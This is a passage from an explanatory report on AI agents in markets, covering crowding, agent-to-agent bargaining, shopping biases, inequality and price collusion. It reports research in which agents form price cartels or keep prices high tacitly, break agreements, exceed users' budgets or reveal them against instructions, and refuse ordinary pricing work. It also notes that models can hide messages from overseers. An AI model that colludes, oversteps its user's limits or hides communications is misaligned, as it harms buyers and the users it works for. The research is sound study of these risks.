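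Using a mix of models helps least when one option is clearly attractive. In the freight simulation, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite carrier on the first day. In one market, that carrier was the cheapest of the highly reliable ones. When the shippers were divided among the three companies' models, the three most popular carriers' combined share of first choices fell from 46% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Product choices probably varied more in the shopping study because fewer products were clearly better than the rest.

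Better models may also agree more, since models that are good at finding the best offer will often find the same one. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross and So (2026) simulated a financial market and found that leading models' actions became more correlated as their capability increased. This reduced risk when the models' shared reasoning was accurate, but increased it when they all received the same misinformation.

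There is weaker evidence that mixing different models can make outcomes worse. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that a mixture of models overloaded a scarce resource more often than identical models did, but less often when the resource was plentiful. The experiment used seven agents running very small, old models such as GPT-2, so we can learn little from it about today's booking agents.

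A traveller might hope to escape the crowd by paying for a better model. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, examined this with the minority game, in which players choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Weaker agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and better agents choose the opposite side with probability q. If f is the share of better agents, the two groups' pulls balance at

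f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, if more than a quarter of the players use the better model and all follow the same rule, their side becomes the crowded one and they lose to the weaker agents.

In a pilot with 11 agents, a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a small advantage over ten Flash-Lite agents, but six Pro agents did worse than the five Flash-Lite agents. The pilot was small and its results were noisy, so it is better evidence that the advantage can reverse as more agents use Pro than of the exact number at which it does.

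### Whether random choice would solve it

Random choice works very well in theory. Fifty commuters who toss coins average 60.8 minutes, less than a minute above the best possible result. If the hundred travellers' agents tossed coins between the two flights, an average of about four would pay the higher fare, and the mean fare would be about 102 euros. The flights are equally good, so tossing a coin would not make any traveller worse off.

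It is difficult to get agents to choose at random. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number that it was free to use, but few choices followed the number and the better model did not regain its advantage. Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. This reduced agreement between copies from about 26% to 12%, still well above the 4% among people. A developer could avoid the problem by having ordinary software draw the number and make the choice, so that the choice wouldn't depend on the model following the number.

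The draw also needs the right odds. If the morning flight has 80 cheap seats and the afternoon flight has 20, a fair coin sends about 50 travellers to each, and about 30 pay the higher fare. With odds of 80 to 20, only about three do. An agent can set those odds only if it knows how many cheap seats each flight has. In the server experiment, the best odds were about 74% for A, but nine agents choosing independently with those odds would still finish an average of only 7.40 of the eight possible jobs.

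A platform may be able to spread demand without asking agents to randomise. Ezaki and colleagues report that when the freight platform showed each carrier's remaining capacity, the three most popular carriers' share of first choices fell from 46% to 29% and the shippers' average gain doubled. Each request changed the capacity that the next agent saw, so the agents no longer all had the same information. This works only when agents choose one after another, so it would not have helped the travellers whose agents all ordered at midnight.

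## Bargaining between stronger and weaker agents

Paying for a better model does not reliably help a traveller avoid crowds, because other people can pay for it too. A better model may help her more when her agent bargains with a single seller, since any money she saves then comes from the seller. If so, people with weaker agents could keep paying slightly more for the same things.

### What two agents divide

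Suppose a traveller would pay up to 120 euros for a guesthouse room and the owner would accept as little as 80. Economists call these limits reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both people better off than no deal, and the 40-euro gap is the surplus their agents divide. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses an agent's share of the surplus as one measure of how well it bargains. At a price p, the traveller's share is

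(120 − p) / (120 − 80).

At 100 euros each side gets half. At 90 euros the traveller gets 75%.

The split depends partly on ability, such as how well an agent chooses its first offer and how quickly it gives way. It also depends on private information. If the owner's agent learns that the traveller would pay 120 euros, it can hold out for 115. Instructions can also change which prices an agent will accept. An owner who tells her agent to accept no less than 95 euros may get a better price, but she loses any guest who would pay only 90.

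The agents can also increase the surplus by negotiating over more than the price. If a late checkout is worth 15 euros to the traveller and costs the owner 5, including it raises the surplus from 40 to 50 euros. At a price of 110 euros, each side then gains 25 euros, compared with 20 euros each at a price of 100 without the late checkout.

### Project Deal

The best evidence from real people and goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Everyone had $100 to spend. The agents posted items, haggled in the office's messaging system, and closed deals without checking with their users.

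Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel with the same people. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants later met to exchange the goods. They learned only after a survey which market was real and how the four differed.

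Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between Opus and Haiku users came from the people themselves. The table shows Anthropic's estimates. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
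| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price effects were about a fifth of the median price of $12. Some individual differences were much larger. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 and got $35.

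The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 gap that Anthropic estimates for the same item, so the two kinds of pairs probably also traded different items.

The price estimates cover only completed deals, and the agents determined which deals were completed. Anthropic notes that the figures might overstate Opus's effect if it found better opportunities. Finding a more eager buyer would still benefit the user, but it is a different skill from haggling.

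Opus may have gained much of its advantage by leaving other participants worse off. The price effects nearly cancel, so upgrading both the buyer and the seller from Haiku to Opus would change the average price by only about 23 cents. Opus users' extra deals could have benefited everyone, but there is little sign that they did. Of the 782 deals across all four markets, 186 were in the real all-Opus market, while the three markets that were not real averaged 199 each. Opus users may simply have made some of the deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

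Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. Opus represented 28 people in one mixed market and Haiku represented them in another. When these people ranked the results, 17 placed their Opus market higher and 11 placed their Haiku market higher.

Such a split could easily be due to chance, but it is only weak evidence that people were indifferent. With only 28 participants, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred the same model. Participants also compared different sets of goods, so someone could reasonably prefer a set with a book she wanted, even at a worse price.

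The sample limits how far these results apply. The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded mostly cheap items with colleagues, using money from their employer. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot and says it did not make the market especially competitive. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so the dollar amounts are unlikely to hold today.

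### Whether instructions help

Some participants in Project Deal wanted their agent to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted it to be aggressive. One told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from aggressive instructions. Aggressive sellers were not reliably more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more, a difference well within the range of chance.

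Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices that were about $26 higher on average, which accounted for nearly all of the difference. The sale price therefore probably depended on the asking price in the seller's instructions rather than on the tone they called for.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a follow-up with a more controlled market, in which employees in six offices exchanged books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference than the instructions. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users. Bad trading mattered much less. A longer chat might therefore help a user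 more than a stronger model or a tougher tone.

Instructions can still matter. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how their agents performed, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own result is in some tension with this work. An MIT competition asked people to write the best possible prompt for a negotiating agent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyses about 120,000 of the resulting negotiations, and a later version covers more than 180,000, with entrants from over 40 countries. According to MIT Sloan, the agents followed some classic principles of human negotiation but also used tactics specific to bargaining between agents. A carefully designed strategy may well achieve more than a single sentence asking an agent to be tough.

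### How large the gap is in simulations

Researchers can test many more pairs of models in simulations than in an office market. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, from electronics to houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Every model played both roles against every other model.

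In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, played both buyer and seller. When a weaker model replaced the buyer, it paid 1–2% more. When a weaker model replaced the seller, it took in 7–14% less. These figures come from only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and the average payment was over $1.4 million, so they probably reflect mainly house sales. In Project Deal, by contrast, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally.

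Some agents also made deals that their users had ruled out. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%, while six of the other models stayed below 3%. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a user wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900. Sellers' agents sometimes sold below cost. Several buyers' agents paid more than the retail price when the budget allowed it, often after telling the seller the budget.

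All nine models are now out of date, and GPT-3.5 was already old when the study appeared. The stronger models made fewer budget errors, so current models probably make even fewer. A payment check like the one in Travelport's demonstration could stop those that remain.

A more capable model doesn't always win a larger share of the surplus. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports on nine newer models from three companies. When copies of one model bargained with each other, the buyer got an average of 70% of the surplus with Qwen models, 50% with Gemini and 40% with OpenAI's. More capable models created more surplus, but the company behind a model predicted who captured it more reliably than capability did. One highly capable Qwen model was the weakest seller against other companies' models. A guesthouse owner who picked the model with the best test scores could therefore get an agent that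 concedes too much.

### Deals that leave money on the table

Losing part of the surplus to the other side is only one way to get a poor deal. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, introduced AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations about shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flats. The agents had to agree on the price and on other terms, such as the length of a lease. In simplified form, the two sides' gains are

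buyer: V − p + b

seller: p − C + s

where V and C are their reservation prices before any extra terms, p is the price, and b and s are what the extra terms are worth to each of them. When the two gains are added, the price cancels out and leaves V − C + b + s. In the guesthouse example, this is 120 − 80 + 15 − 5 = 50 euros. Haggling over the price only moves money between the two sides, so agents can increase the total only by finding better terms.

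The agents nearly always reached a deal, running out of time in 0.6–8.2% of tasks, depending on the model. But their deals captured on average 57–67% of the largest possible surplus. For every model, fewer than one deal in ten both came close to the maximum and split the surplus fairly evenly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the maximum most often, in 21% of its deals, but many of those deals were lopsided.

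AgenticPay shows that two copies of the same model can reach a very unequal deal, so giving everyone the same model would not guarantee even splits. Each model bargained only against copies of itself, so the paper does not show what happens when a strong agent meets a weak one.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.3 out of 100. This is better than it sounds, because the score multiplies the two sides' shares of the possible surplus and so falls steeply when a deal is imperfect. The guesthouse deal at 100 euros without a late checkout captures 80% of the surplus but would score only about 71, even if the agents agreed on it at once. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are much newer than the models Zhu and colleagues tested, but they too have successors, which may be better at finding terms such as the late checkout.

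### What a shopping agent gives away

An agent needs to know something about its user to find her a suitable product, but a seller may be able to work out from the agent's behaviour how much she would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested this with agents shopping for headphones. Some agents received a description of a consumer, such as a graduate student on a very tight budget or a serious audiophile, but no amount of money. Others received a budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. The researchers assigned each shopper a target maximum price between $50 and $500. Another agent then read the shopper's conversation with the seller and estimated that price.

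The table shows how much the average estimate rose for each extra dollar in the target. A value of 1 means the estimates rose as much as the targets did, and 0 means the conversation revealed nothing about the target.

| What the shopping agent received | What the estimating agent read | Rise per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the consumer | Full conversation | $1.00 |
| Description of the consumer | Conversation without details about who she was | $0.93 |
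| Description without financial words | Full conversation | $0.85 |
| Secret budget | Full conversation | $0.21 |

Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence, because the agent shops in a way that fits the person it represents. An agent for the student may spend several messages on whether a better pair is worth another $40, while one for the audiophile asks about lossless sound and doesn't object to a $400 price. Removing the student's occupation from the conversation therefore hides little. Telling the agent to keep quiet would not help much either, since it never states a number.

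Stating a secret budget gave away much less in this test. That may not be true of every agent, since many buyers in the study by Zhu and colleagues revealed their budgets even though their instructions discouraged it.

The experiment measured what a seller could learn. It did not measure how much a buyer would lose, because the seller's agent had fixed list prices and never used the estimates to charge more. Claude Haiku 4.5, which now has a successor, played the buyer, the seller and the estimating agent, and a model may interpret a copy of itself more easily than it would a different model. The targets for the estimates were also the researchers' own assumptions about what such consumers would pay. Although 58% of the estimates fell within a quarter of the target, individual estimates were often wrong.

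Project Swap suggests that agents do better when they know more about their users, but the same knowledge can help the seller. Alavi and Nozari propose routing requests through an intermediary that hides which consumer is asking, though users would lose some personalisation.

### When the price is fixed

If a shop charges everyone the same price, a strong negotiator loses much of its advantage. But agents also differ in how well they choose products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tested this in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. With a 1% discount, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time.

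With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move allowed a price increase of about 17%. A badge reading "Overall Pick" raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

Telling the agents to ignore position had little effect, but telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to it. A clear instruction may therefore help more in a shop than an aggressive tone did in Project Deal.

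Sellers can also use AI to make their products more appealing to buyers' agents. When another model rewrote a product's description without inventing features, sales rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, in one case by almost 24 percentage points. This is ordinary marketing aimed at AI agents, unlike the manipulation that researchers have tested in the simulated Magentic Marketplace.

Newer versions have replaced the models in this study, and failures declined with each release, but recent tests suggest that the problem persists. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The eight models they tested were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they had only a vague instruction and inspecting product details carried an artificial cost. In a Visa test described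 in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), shopping agents failed nearly half of their tasks, and those from Gemini and Muse did best. Bargaining matters less when prices are fixed, but the choice of agent can still cost a user money.

### Whether unequal agents would widen inequality

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines its subject as differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. People with more money could buy better agents, get better deals and so become richer still. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that people with weaker agents predictably lose out, but leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequalities.

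Project Deal and the simulations suggest that a better agent can get a better deal. They do not show that richer people would have the better agents, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and the simulations had no real users.

Access to a strong model may not depend much on income. A better model that saves $2.45 on a purchase is worth using if it costs less than $2.45 extra to run, as it probably does for a short exchange of text messages. But someone who bargains only twice a year might never earn back the cost of a monthly subscription.

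The gap between consumers and companies seems harder to close. Zhu and colleagues warn that people using small models on their own devices may have to negotiate with merchants that run large ones in data centres. A hotel chain also bargains thousands of times, so it can test which model and prompt work best, while a traveller cannot learn much from three bookings a year.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions two remedies that others have proposed. One is a baseline service that gives everyone an adequate agent, which would help most if the main problem is access. The other is to certify agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. But that could shut people with weak agents out of the markets with the best offers, and the lopsided deals between equally matched agents in AgenticPay suggest that it would not ensure fair splits. The paper also predicts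 that agents will reduce the power that large platforms have over their users, which could help people with modest agents too.

People differ greatly in how well they haggle, and agents could narrow this gap. *PieArena* (2026) compared AI agents with MBA students in 167 human negotiation sessions and found that leading agents negotiated at the students' level. Such an agent would help a shy buyer more than a professional purchaser. In Project Deal, people who wanted their agent to be friendly did about as well as those who wanted it to be aggressive, after adjusting for differences in asking prices. But an agent can't easily correct a user who undervalues her own things, so confident people would keep some of their advantage.

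The agents' mistakes hurt different people in different ways. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, overspending affected users with small budgets. Users with large budgets got discounts up to nine percentage points smaller because their agents accepted offers too early. Sellers that estimate what each buyer would pay might likewise charge wealthier people more. But someone who urgently needs a room will also pay more, whatever her income. The estimates can also be too high. In the headphone experiment, they averaged $88 for the student with a $50 limit.

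Even a free and excellent agent helps only those who are willing to use it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied this with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip colour was worth a different amount to each player, so they could all gain by trading. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced:

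- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move without asking for approval.

Players could also ignore the help and act alone. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser again, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. Yet only access to the delegate seemed to raise the group's total gains. Groups without AI in an earlier study had achieved 54% of the possible surplus. The delegate added about 8 percentage points to this, the coach 3 and the adviser less than 1. The delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

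Players often weakened the AI's suggestions. They changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, usually making the trades smaller, and only 31% revised an offer after hearing from the coach. The AI took more than ten seconds of each one-minute turn, which left players little time to consider its advice. Someone booking a hotel would have more time, and might have good reasons for wanting to make the final decision.

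In the delegate games, players who never used the AI to make offers gained about 22% more than players in groups without AI, and slightly more than players who did use it. This is weak evidence against the fear that agents will exploit anyone who bargains by hand. The difference could be due to chance, and the players who chose to act alone may have been better traders. All three players in a group also had access to the same model, so the experiment did not test what happens when one person has a much better agent than the others.

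## Agents that keep prices high without being told to

A traveller's agent gets much of its bargaining power from competition between sellers, because it can turn down an expensive hotel for a cheaper one. That power disappears if the hotels' pricing agents collude and all keep prices high. This can happen even when each hotel has only told its agent to make as much profit as possible.

### Why two airlines may charge the same fare

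Two airlines that both charge 200 euros for a flight to Lisbon may have quite different reasons, and the law treats those reasons differently.

| Reason | Example | Usual position under US and EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | The airlines promise each other not to go below 200 euros. | Illegal |
| Tacit collusion | Each airline keeps its fare high because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut. They never discuss it. | Usually legal without evidence of an agreement or similar contact |
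| Ordinary parallel pricing | Fuel becomes more expensive, and both airlines raise their fares. | Legal |

Passengers may pay as much under tacit collusion as under an explicit agreement. But while a court can order companies to stop discussing prices, it can hardly order an airline to ignore fares that anyone can look up.

Investigators usually prove an agreement with evidence of contact between people, such as emails or meetings. Pricing agents may reach the same high prices without exchanging a message, or make an agreement in messages that no employee reads. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, cite the economist Timo Klein's warning that businesses "may not even be aware of what strategy the algorithm has learned". They asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, and it answered that it would not. A merchant who believed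 this answer could still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

A company may be held responsible even if it did not know its agents were keeping prices high. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Economists often use "algorithmic collusion" to mean any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) avoids the term because of its legal meaning. The experiments below measure prices or market shares, so they do not show whether a court would find an illegal agreement.

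### How high fares can sustain themselves

Suppose two airlines fly the same route and their pricing agents set fares once a day. When both fares are high, each airline earns 10 a day. An airline that undercuts the other earns 15 that day, because it takes many of the other's passengers. The other then cuts its fare too, and each earns 6 a day in the price war that follows.

Undercutting therefore brings an extra 5 today and costs 4 on every later day. Each day of delay multiplies the value of a profit by a weight δ, so a profit of 1 tomorrow is worth δ today, and a profit of 1 the day after is worth δ². The weight is below 1 because later money is worth slightly less and the market may change in the meantime.

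Assume that each agent keeps its fare high as long as the other does, and switches to low fares for good after any undercutting. Keeping fares high is then worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ),

and undercutting is worth

15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping fares high is at least as good when

δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9.

The numerator is the extra profit from undercutting for one day, and the denominator is the drop in profit from that day to a day in the price war. High fares are harder to sustain when undercutting is more profitable, and easier to sustain when the price war is harsher.

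Agents that set fares daily easily meet this condition. Even at an interest rate of 10% a year, the weight on the next day's profit is about 0.9997. Fast reactions also help keep fares high, because software that checks fares every minute leaves almost no time to profit from a cut. If the other airline needed two days to respond, the undercutter would earn 15 twice and the threshold would rise to about 0.75.

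The condition shows only that high fares can last. Charging low fares every day is also an equilibrium, since an airline that raised its fare alone would lose passengers. Bichler and colleagues point out that the theory does not predict which outcome a particular pair of agents will reach, so researchers have to run the agents to find out.

### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing algorithms would keep prices high without being told to. They used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much profit each price brings in the long run. After long training, the algorithms charged more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, then raised them again over several rounds.

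Many economists doubted that this would happen in practice, because the training is slow and expensive and competitors could exploit the algorithms. But there is some evidence from real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing raised margins only if all local competitors used it.

Language models can keep prices high without such training. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, two agents based on GPT-4 each set the price for one seller over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for the next round, but could not send messages to the other. The researchers instructed the agents to seek high long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

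The competitive price in this market (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would have charged 1.92. When the agents were told that pricing below their competitor usually sells more, they charged 1.69 on average. When their instructions stressed profit instead, they charged even more, and their profits came close to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues then reset the simulation to earlier rounds and replaced the agents' plans. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised prices by 0.039 on average, while one about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The plans therefore affected prices, but each change was less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so concern about price wars probably explains only part of the result.

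Under the airline calculation, telling the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit should lower δ and make them compete harder, but the average price stayed at 1.69. Keppo and colleagues got the expected result with DeepSeek-R1 by giving agents different time horizons. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, a patient agent paired with a short-sighted one charged 10% more, and two short-sighted agents charged practically no more.

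The problem persists in models much newer than GPT-4. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the instructions that stressed profit, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72.

### Dividing a market, and what enforced rules changed

Sellers can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models did this in a game where companies choose how much to produce. In *Institutional AI* (January 2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues used the same kind of game to test remedies.

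Two companies each decide how much of two goods to make, and the price of a good falls as their combined output rises. If each company concentrates on a different good, both face little competition. The researchers scored this division of the market from 0 to 4 by comparing it with the Nash equilibrium, and called a score of 4 severe. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against one another, with 90 runs for each set of rules.

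| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 50% |
| A written ban in the agents' instructions | 3.0 | 44.4% |
| Published rules with sanctions | 1.8 | 5.6% |

Under the published rules, ordinary software checked output and market shares for signs of collusion. It first warned the company, then fined it 35% of its profit for the round. Fines could rise to 75% and then 100%, followed by a suspension from the market. A company could regain good standing by competing again. Each agent received a notice of its status every round.

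The software issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Agents therefore still started to divide the market, but the sanctions usually kept the division from becoming severe.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for when sanctions deter collusion:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the airline example, Δπ is 10 − 6 = 4 a day. If the chance of a sanction is one in four, the sanction has to cost the airline at least 16.

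The drop from 50% to 5.6% probably overstates the benefit to buyers. The software penalised concentration and specialisation, and the score measured the same two things, so agents could improve the score just by avoiding those warning signs. Total profits fell by only about 16%, and the fines may account for part of that fall.

The written ban had no penalty attached, so its failure is weak evidence of how agents would respond to a law that courts enforce. The effect of a ban also varied. With GPT-5 Mini on both sides, the average score rose from 2.9 to 3.6 under the ban, whereas Keppo and colleagues found that the same model responded to an instruction against collusion in their pricing game. A company therefore cannot safely assume that one sentence in the instructions will prevent collusion.

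### When competing agents can send messages

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pricing game with three to eight agents, in the same article as its experiment on incompatible tasks. All the agents paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which would be a cartel if companies run by people did it. One agent had written in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

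Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but does not report how high the prices were. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed fiercely, so the matching alone is weak evidence of collusion.

An agreement between agents may also collapse, as a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs shows. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to make as much money as possible. In an "arena" version, several models manage machines at the same location and can email each other.

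Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to penalise Opus, but management never intervened.

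The cut reduced Sol's margin on each bottle from 65 cents to 64. If Sol won all three machines' customers, it would sell three times as much. But buyers saved almost nothing, because the new price was only a cent below the agreed minimum.

Models vary a lot in whether they join such agreements, even when they come from the same company. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Neither of the two newer rivals it played against in four games colluded, and one of them, GPT-6 Sol, won three of those games. Earlier in the year, Claude Fable 5 had formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations (Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*).

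The reasons for refusing may matter too. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model as reasoning that colluding would be "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 referred to ethics and integrity. A model that refuses mainly because it expects a penalty might collude where it expects none. Each model played only a few games, and the models knew or suspected that the business was not always real, so the counts are a poor guide to how often they would collude when selling real goods.

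### More sellers and less similar agents

Most of these markets had two or three sellers. Suppose five airlines shared the same total profits as the two in the example, and an undercutter still earned 15. Each would earn 4 at high fares and 2.4 in a price war, so the threshold would rise from 0.56 to about 0.87. Agents that set prices daily could still meet it, but they would first have to settle on the same high fare without discussing it.

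Keppo and colleagues found that keeping prices high became harder as the number of sellers grew. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. The risk therefore seems greater on a flight route with two or three airlines than among the hundreds of hotels in a large city.

Real sellers also have different information and software. When one of two agents had less data about its competitor's past prices, the increase fell from 22% to 7%. It was between 2% and 8% when a language model competed with a Q-learning algorithm. But it was still 21% when a larger language model competed with a smaller one, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found about as much collusion between different companies' models as between copies of the same model.

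Demand in the simulations was also much steadier than demand for most flights. Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and still found high prices, but the changes were small. A holiday weekend or a cancelled conference can change demand for a flight far more.

How a company uses a model may matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw the competitor's past prices and chose a price every round kept prices high when competing against copies of themselves. Agents that received only a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

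### Buyers' agents that search harder

Buyers will have agents too, and an agent can compare every fare on a route in seconds, which should make undercutting more attractive. If buyers' agents always find the cheapest fare, an airline that undercuts its only competitor by a euro takes nearly the whole market and earns about 20 instead of 15. The threshold for δ then rises to (20 − 10)/(20 − 6), or about 0.71.

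The same searching also makes a price war worse for the airlines. If it lowers their profits in a war from 6 to 2, the threshold becomes (20 − 10)/(20 − 2) = 5/9, its original value. These numbers are invented, and with others the two effects might not cancel out. Better search helps buyers when sellers compete, but it doesn't reliably stop sellers from colluding.

Sellers may also exploit buyers' agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of shopping agents. For example, if agents favour products in the top row, the platform gains by selling that position and the seller gains by charging more for a product placed there.

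### Detecting and deterring collusion

An authority could compare prices with an estimate of the competitive level, but it would need to know the sellers' costs and how buyers respond to prices. In a simulation, it could instead lower one seller's price and check whether the others punish the cut. Fish and colleagues found signs of such punishment in their price data, and the punishment was stronger with the instructions that led to higher prices.

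Such a test would miss some cases. Bichler and colleagues ran a simple learning method called UCB against itself, and prices stayed near the maximum even though each copy learned only from its own profits. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) also reports that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that checking the model and its instructions is not enough, because the seller's setup matters so much. An auditor would also need to know what data the agent receives and how often it changes prices.

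Messages between agents are better evidence of an explicit agreement, if the companies keep them. Research suggests that models can hide information in text that looks harmless, so reading the messages may not reveal every agreement.

Other measures make collusion harder. Authorities can limit how much data competitors share, as the US Justice Department sought to do in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues' experiment with unequal data gives this approach some support. Platforms could also show cheaper sellers more prominently, an idea researchers developed for Q-learning algorithms.

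These measures have to allow cooperation that people want. When a storm cancels a flight, passengers benefit if the airlines' agents agree to take each other's stranded travellers, even though that requires competitors to discuss seats and perhaps prices. An agent that refused all such contact would be safe from forming a cartel but much less useful. Some early models were too cautious even without a competitor. In a test by Fish and colleagues, Claude 2.1 was the only seller, and it refused to continue setting prices in two of three runs, in one of them because its advice might "manipulate prices".

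## Agents that deceive or manipulate other agents

An agent for a hotel can win a booking with a false description of the hotel's rooms. The traveller's agent often has little to check the description against, because much of its information about the hotel comes from text that the hotel wrote.

### How an offer can mislead the agent that reads it

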